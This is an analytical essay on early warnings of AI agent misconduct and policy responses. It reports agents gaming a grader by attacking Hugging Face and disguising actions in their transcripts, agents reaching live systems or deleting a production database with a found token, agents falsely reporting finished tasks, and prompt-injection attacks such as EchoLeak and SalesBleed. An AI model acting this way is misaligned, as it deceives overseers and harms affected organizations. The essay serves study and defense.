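
OpenAI is also writing *severity-based triggers*, which assign a response to each level of misaligned behavior in advance. They will cover agents that try to get around boundaries, coordinate without authorization or defeat another company's security. During training, OpenAI will leave the mildest problems until the next run, change the current run for more serious ones, and contain the worst immediately. These triggers would have given the team in May something definite to do. However, the listed behaviors closely match what happened in July, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

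The company also took more expensive measures. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the company then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

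There were other reasons for the halt besides the break-in. The blog thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, which it would soon classify as Critical. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the delay a pause in June would have prevented.

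### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist to study the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

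Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the work, but they believed an automated grader would read the records of their actions and fail them for cheating.

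OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the grader worked so that they could fool it. In its post, OpenAI partly agrees, and adds that the kind of grader the agents feared did not exist. The grader OpenAI used never checked how an agent got its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

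This difference affects the remedy. If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by keeping answers off the internet. But agents trying to deceive a grader can benefit from attacking anything that might contain information about it. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would address more of the problem than keeping answers offline. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely or ask for help in such cases.

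The most worrying finding for anyone who relies on early signals may be that agents tampered with the records of what they had done. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained actions that an agent had disguised. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the logs and transcripts are different records. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

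The investigators acknowledged weaknesses in their work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text), too many to read in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Some of the attackers were copies of the same model. The investigators caught mistakes in its analysis and found that it sided with the agents too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

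### Other developers check their records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for similar cases, according to TechFeed. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had reached the live systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued after recognizing that it had probably reached a real system.

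Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who checked 10,000 of those runs at random would have had a 64% chance of finding none of the six. Before the summer, a developer could truthfully have said it knew of no such incidents, but that would have been very weak evidence that there were none.

Anthropic's view of its incidents also changed. TechFeed describes the main cause as a failure of containment. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) it judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI's responders had faced the same choice on 5 July, between treating an incident as a configuration failure and treating it as a problem with the model. The choice matters because a developer that blames only the configuration will fix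 that and may leave the model unchanged.

Other organizations reported cases too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed one involving Claude. Axios reports that Meta said its models had hacked real systems during testing. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic's count is especially useful because it includes the number of runs searched. Without that number, a developer that searches thoroughly will appear more dangerous than others because it finds more incidents.

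In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, citing "new, disturbing evidence", and sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senator Richard Blumenthal had sent his own questions on 9 September.

### Who should investigate?

METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal, under which developers would record all incidents in which agents misbehave, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones.

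Such an investigation would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the root cause, such as a training run that had rewarded similar behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. METR thinks a full investigation could take months, so it suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts.

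The work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. OpenAI chose the period and agreed seven questions with the investigators.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, covering just over 90% of the agents' activity on it |
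| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed scope |
| An assessment of the planned remedies | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators took no payment, and they said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. These terms are a reasonable basis for trusting what Wijk and colleagues say about the agents, but they provide no check on OpenAI's account of how the behavior arose in training, which rests on the company's own searches. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards for breaking out of their tasks in this way, and that such behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. If that is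 right, the earliest signals were in the training records before anyone saw an agent use the message board.

METR's proposal is mainly about why agents misbehave, but people made the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, and the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI had handled the incident. Arnold and Llerena, two writers quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body modeled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony. Its investigators could ask the on-call staff what they knew on 27 June and why they thought the run could continue.

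## How should companies that use AI agents treat early signals?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could read its agents' chains of thought and change how it trained its next models. Most companies that use AI agents can do neither, because somebody else built the model. But they do set the permissions that determine which data an agent can read, which actions it can take, and which of those actions a person must approve first. Their early signals come from researchers who attack similar products, accidents at other companies, and their own agents' small failures.

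Researchers' demonstrations often use *prompt injection*, which Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes as tricking a model into doing what it is normally prevented from doing. With an agent, the text that tricks the model doesn't have to come from the user. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of words, so it may treat part of the material as an instruction. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how this could happen at Bunq, a digital bank. An attacker sends a customer €0.02 and hides instructions in the payment description. When the customer asks the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant reads the instructions and can then show the customer a convincing fraudulent message. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41,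 sells security for AI agents, but Bunq's assistant did have the flaw.

### EchoLeak and SalesBleed

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a worker's email and documents. An attacker could send one email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would leak private information without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack, named EchoLeak, got past a filter meant to catch prompt injection and a safeguard that removes links (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*).

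Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, as Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June and said that no attacker had obtained sensitive user data. Three days later, CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that criminals could automate the attack and rated its technical impact "total", according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). EchoLeak did not qualify for CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, which requires at least an attempted attack.

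As far as anyone knows, Microsoft fixed the flaw in time. But its customers had been open to the attack for about four months before they heard of it, and by then there was nothing left to repair. They could still ask what the next such flaw would expose. On the day of the advisory, Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that a dozen products had already had the same kind of problem. He blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Customers can't repair Copilot themselves, but they can often remove one of these three conditions.

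Fifteen months later, on 24 September 2026, the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, a very similar attack that targeted the Agentforce agents Salesforce sells for handling customer records. According to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), a stranger could hide instructions in a company's public inquiry form. When an agent later processed the inquiry, it would look up company names and deal sizes and leak them past a safeguard designed to prevent such leaks. Zenity had reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

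If a company had responded to EchoLeak by listing every agent with Willison's three ingredients, it would have had over a year to limit what its Agentforce agents could reach before SalesBleed. Treating EchoLeak as only a Microsoft problem would have left it no better prepared. Such limits help even when the vendor's safeguards fail, just as the floor vents that the NTSB wanted for the DC-10 would help even if the cargo door's lock failed.

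### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, one deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The founder described the incident in a furious post the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live data at Railway, the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars.

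*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion. The outage was therefore an accident, but there was also a near miss, because the company narrowly avoided permanently losing three months of bookings.

Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which other software uses, deleted things immediately. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the API now allows 48 hours too. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks, while Railway says that narrower ones existed but its set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to get. On either account, PocketOS had created the token to manage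 web addresses and didn't know it could delete a database.

Cursor's instructions told the agent never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's answer to a later question is new text and may have little to do with what led to the deletion. The token and the command are better evidence. Crane's main conclusion doesn't depend on the confession. He argues that written instructions to a model are only advice and that the real limits have to be in the systems the agent uses, and PocketOS's experience supports him.

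Crane also lists earlier cases in which Cursor ignored its users. In one, from December 2025, the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. As with the near misses at tanks that exploded, nobody has compared these cases with the number of Cursor sessions in which nothing went wrong. But they were enough to justify taking an afternoon to check what credentials an agent could find.

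### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study led from Northeastern University in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six AI agents. Each agent had its own virtual computer, a long-term memory and unrestricted use of the command line. The agents had email accounts and talked with their owners and others over Discord, a chat service. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

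The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it offered a "nuclear" option. After she approved it twice, the agent reset its whole email set-up and lost access to its own mail. In several other cases, agents reported they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

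The study looked for single counterexamples, so it gives no failure rates. It also let untrusted people talk to the agents, which the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran them, warns against. The breaches are therefore weak evidence for a company whose agent deals only with a few trusted employees, but they are more relevant to one whose agent answers the public, because it has chosen the conditions the advice warns against. The false reports of success are relevant to both, because a company that relies on its agents' summaries will miss some of their failures.

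### Have companies just been lucky?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks companies are doing with agents what NASA did with the O-rings, which he calls, using Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the core of his argument, which is that models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker can write part of what they read, yet companies let them take consequential actions anyway. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their checks or drop human review, and come to confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

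Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, worries that nobody will care until an attack does real economic harm. In January he forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year (Willison, 2026, *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*). He said he was one of the people who give agents almost unlimited access and feel reassured each time nothing bad happens to their computer. He also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that it never happens.

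Willison's failed forecasts are a decent argument against acting on early warnings. Many companies have used agents without serious loss, and a company that had withdrawn its agents at his first warning would have given up a lot of useful work to avoid an attack that didn't happen.

This appears to be changing. In May 2026 an attacker used a message in Morse code to make two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The loss was real, though far less serious than the Challenger disaster. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way.

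A clean record is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. An accident like PocketOS's can happen without an attacker, so every session tests for it. After 10,000 sessions without an accident, the rule of three puts the accident rate below about 0.03% per session, if the model and its permissions have stayed the same. The company can't guarantee this, because the vendor may update the model.

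A clean record is evidence that an agent resists prompt injection only if somebody has tried to attack it. An agent that nobody attacks will have a clean record even after a million sessions. But if an attack worked 30% of the time, ten attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time, so ten failed attempts are fairly strong evidence that the success rate is lower. A company that doesn't know how often people have tried to hijack its agent can't tell whether its clean record is due to the agent's resistance or a lack of attacks.

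Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, found that experienced users let it act without asking permission more than 40% of the time, for up to 45 minutes at a stretch, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026). Anthropic benefits if customers feel comfortable leaving its agent alone. The figures also describe individual users, so they don't show how many companies have a policy on approvals.

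Rehberger could cite that 40% as normalized deviance, but it could also reflect good judgment if people turn off approvals mainly for work they can easily undo. Someone who has to approve 200 harmless steps a day will probably stop reading them, which is another form of alarm fatigue. Keeping only a few approvals, for irreversible actions, may then be safer than keeping them all. As with the O-rings, it matters whether people have a reason to relax the standard besides a clean record.

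### A decision about customer records

Suppose a company has an agent that reads customers' messages and updates their records, and a researcher publishes an attack like SalesBleed on a similar product. The company estimates that a successful attack would cost it and its customers $2 million (the figures here are invented). It has three options. It can keep better logs to catch an attack sooner. It can keep those logs and also require a person to approve any irreversible action. Or it can withdraw the agent's access and pay staff $400,000 a year to do the work.

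| Option | Cost per year | Share of the loss it prevents | Chance of a loss above which it beats the option before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log more | $5,000 | 25% | 1% |
| Log more and require approval | $65,000 | 75% | 6% |
| Withdraw access | $400,000 | 100% | 67% |

Each threshold comes from applying the usual formula to the extra cost and extra protection of that step. Withdrawing access would be worthwhile at 20% if the only alternative were doing nothing, but because requiring approval costs less, the threshold rises to 67%.

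A company can estimate the chance that an attack will cause a loss this year by multiplying the chance that somebody tries it by the chance that it works on the company's own agent.

| Evidence | Works here | Somebody tries it | Chance of a loss | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings about agents | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | No change |
| Published attack on a similar product | 30% | 10% | 3% | Log more |
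| The company's own test succeeds | 100% | 10% | 10% | Require approval |
| Criminals also attack similar companies | 100% | 50% | 50% | Require approval |
| A stranger's hidden instructions turn up in the company's records | 100% | 90% | 90% | Withdraw access |

By itself, the published attack justifies a test but little else. The attack has a 30% chance of succeeding in the test, in which case the company would save an average of $40,000 a year by requiring approval instead of relying on logs. A reliable test is therefore worth up to $12,000. A failed attack would be weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better attacker might get through. Waiting to see whether criminals succeed would save the price of the test but risk $2 million.

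Approvals take a week or two to set up, and until then a company can either rely on logging alone or withdraw the agent's access. Withdrawing access is better when the chance of a loss is above about 26%. If criminals are already attacking similar companies, the company should suspend the agent's access until approvals are ready.

The 75% figure depends on people reading what they approve. If they approve almost everything, and approvals add only 10 percentage points of protection beyond what logs provide, the threshold for requiring approval rises from 6% to 30%. A delay like Railway's 48 hours may work better for deletions because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention when the agent acts, but it can't bring back data that has left the company. SalesBleed didn't need to change any records, so requiring approval only for edits and deletions would not have stopped it. Companies have to treat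 sending data out as irreversible too, and may have to block links and images that carry data instead of asking someone to approve each one.

### What to log

When an agent reads a hidden instruction and no harm follows, the model may have ignored the instruction, tried to follow it but lacked permission, or followed it and been caught by an employee in time. A company that logs only harm will record all three cases as uneventful, although they differ greatly in how much protection was left.

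*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to tell such cases apart. The basic record covers the user's request, any outside material the agent read, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and what each filter did, all with times and version numbers. For each tool, investigators also need to know what the agent tried to do with it, what the tool returned, what state it was in before and after, and how the agent got access. Knowing how the agent got access would be most useful in a case like PocketOS's. If an agent picks up a credential that nobody gave it for the task, that is a near miss even if it then does something harmless.

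The vendor holds some of the information a company needs to interpret an early signal. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the EchoLeak attack on Copilot from public sources. They could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those faults may need different fixes. A customer that wants access to the model's reasoning and a history of changes to the product should ask for them before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

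Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a set period, and for longer if the agent handles money or has access to people's accounts. They mention that Anthropic's default was 30 days, which would often be too short for a company that wants to check whether anyone has used a newly published attack against it. About five months passed between Aim Labs' report of EchoLeak and Microsoft's advisory, and about three between Zenity's report of SalesBleed and its publication. Six months of logs would have covered both periods, but they would also contain customers' private data, which the company would have to protect from the same attackers.

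The agent should not be able to edit its own logs, since some of OpenAI's agents disguised their actions in the transcripts. The company should also check the model's written reasoning, because Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always match how the model arrived at its actions. The company can compare the log with the actual records. For example, if the agent reports that it deleted a file, somebody should occasionally check whether the file is still there.

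## What evidence lets a government act on AI, and what evidence obliges it to?

A company that finds instructions an outsider has hidden in its records can disconnect its own AI agent the same day. A government acts through laws and orders that bind many companies, take longer to write and are harder to undo. It also depends on AI developers for much of its evidence.

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, calls the resulting problem the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

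A law written early can go wrong. Some laws, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than the law's drafters expected.

Waiting for conclusive evidence has its own problems. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and developers keep much of what they know private. Major laws usually take years to pass, so a government that starts drafting only once it has that evidence will be years late. Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and poor coordination between governments can block action even when the evidence is good.

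### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged the veto, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

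*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to arguments for waiting to regulate AI, including the following three. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once it is clear what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues say that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policy.

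Bommasani's version is the strongest because it ties the standard of evidence to the action. A licensing law would delay useful products and would be hard to repeal once companies and officials had built their routines around it. Casado's test is also useful, since a rule can only reduce the risk that comes from the thing it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a made-up probability shouldn't justify a drastic law. But the lack of an estimate doesn't mean the risk is low, and some precautions are worth taking across a wide range of estimates.

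Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, and no rule required one. A government that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may wait indefinitely if companies disclose only what suits them.

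They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that people can use such calls to stall, but not that Bommasani's group is doing so. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the group's seventeen members had industry ties that their article didn't disclose. This is a reason to examine the group's argument more closely, but it doesn't refute the argument.

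Their better criticism is that the group's four milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when governments have met them. One is a taxonomy of AI risks, which arguably existed already. Anyone who asks a government to wait should be able to say what result would satisfy them, which the cigarette companies never did.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce understanding.

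They list fifteen such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports. In February 2025, they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine and that the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for studying AI.

### Early laws that mainly produce evidence

Someone might support a reporting law but oppose a license because of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting costs developers $20 million a year and lets the government prevent 5% of a $200 billion catastrophe, while licensing costs $10 billion a year and prevents half of it. By the action-threshold formula, the reporting law is worthwhile if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is above 0.2%, and the license if it is above 10%. A person who puts the probability at 1% would want the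 reporting law but not yet the license.

The 5% depends on somebody using the reports. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", but they base this on comparing the paperwork with a long list of possible harms from AI. It would be fairer to compare it with the harm that the paperwork would prevent.

This middle position has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, urges governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. Newsom also moved toward this position a year after vetoing SB 1047, when he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and all developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents.

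New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the code's main deadlines, which start when a developer becomes aware of an incident.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Do near misses count? | Deadline |
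|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from loss of control, or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Only deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
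| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | A serious breach counts even if nobody is hurt | 5 days for a breach, 15 days for serious harm |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Auditors could find incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report.

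### What the reporting rules miss

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face came nowhere near that. Some agents disguised their actions in the records, but this would count as deception under the law only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue either way. The European code fits the break-in better because it covers serious security breaches even when nobody is injured.

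It is harder to see which of these rules would have required OpenAI to report the earlier warnings. When its staff traced the alert of 27 June to the company's own agents, they knew of no one the agents had hurt and no outside system they had breached. The EU's five-day reporting period could start only when OpenAI discovered the break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the posts for weeks without disclosing them. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as misaligned behavior similar to cases it had already shared, and that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting it. That isn't quite right, since OpenAI had signed the European code, although the posts fit none of the code's categories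 neatly because they were not a security breach and did no measurable harm. OpenAI promised to publish its own framework within weeks.

The International Health Regulations make countries report serious and unusual events before anyone knows the cause. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever agents cross a boundary their developer set and the developer can't explain why. One objection is that regulators would get too many trivial reports to handle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles this by screening out most of the reports it receives, but an AI regulator would have to build the expertise to do the same.

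These duties also fall mainly on developers. From 2027 California must publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year, but SB 53 doesn't oblige the state to investigate a report or restrict a model in response. A government could bind itself further by promising, for example, to open an investigation within a week of any report that AI agents had entered another organization's systems, and to publish its reasons if it decided to do nothing. That would commit it to an inquiry, which is a small step, and leave bigger decisions until it knew more.

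### Eighteen days in June 2026

The US government can also act quickly on little public evidence. In June 2026, for example, it restricted two models that Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Word of this reached the government, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

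The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

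David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the same jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. If so, the government had tried a milder step before the order.

The demonstration proved that somebody could get past the safeguards at least once, but not what an attacker would gain by doing so, which is Casado's question about added risk. Anthropic found that the older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce the results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, withdrawing Fable prevented almost none of the harm, so the order wasn't worth imposing however likely an attack was. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion,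 and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders could not check that evaluation. Kessler said assessing models was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said no such review was required.

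Some lawyers who criticized the order thought the government had a real concern. The government's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for using the second provision to restrict every foreign person in the world.

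A more basic legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the authority plausible on its face but doubted that it clearly covered remote use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls extending it to remote use "a considerable stretch". The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

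On 26 June the department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the order on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and the government's testers agreed that the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised to work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Spencer Fane notes that the withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no right to a hearing or appeal.

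A temporary halt on uncertain evidence can be reasonable, as it was when the FAA grounded the 787 without knowing why its batteries had failed. But that order was public and applied to every American airline that flew the aircraft, while the June order went privately to one company. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release a new model. Singling out Anthropic suggests that the government either had evidence specific to Fable or wasn't applying a general rule. People suspected the second because the government and Anthropic had been in a dispute for months over military use of the company's models.

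Anthropic didn't object to the power itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the government should be able to block dangerous models and had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a law with clear standards and a defined process.

A presidential order of 2 June called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework in early August but kept it private, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary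 route. Developers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, but the public can't see what evidence would lead the government to stop a release.

### Do warnings move governments?

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act after a *warning shot*, a visible failure that alarms people without being catastrophic. Some precedents support this expectation. The FAA ordered the DC-10 repairs within days of the Paris crash, and Congress strengthened American drug law soon after the thalidomide disaster.

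*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much more skeptical. The book calls for a halt to frontier AI development. According to the article, people said in 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". People excused each case, for instance because the test was contrived or the model did it only occasionally. When a model later tries a little harder, the behavior is no longer news. This is close to the normalization of deviance at NASA, except that the public gets used to the behavior as well as the engineers.

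The website's other example is COVID-19. Some experts think the virus may have escaped from a laboratory, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. A shock can also produce the wrong response. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might argue that the world needed better AI for defense sooner.

The COVID example is weaker than it looks, because governments did respond to the pandemic in other ways, such as amending the International Health Regulations. Whether a warning has worked depends on the response people wanted, so those who want a worldwide halt will count more warnings as failures than those who want better reporting.

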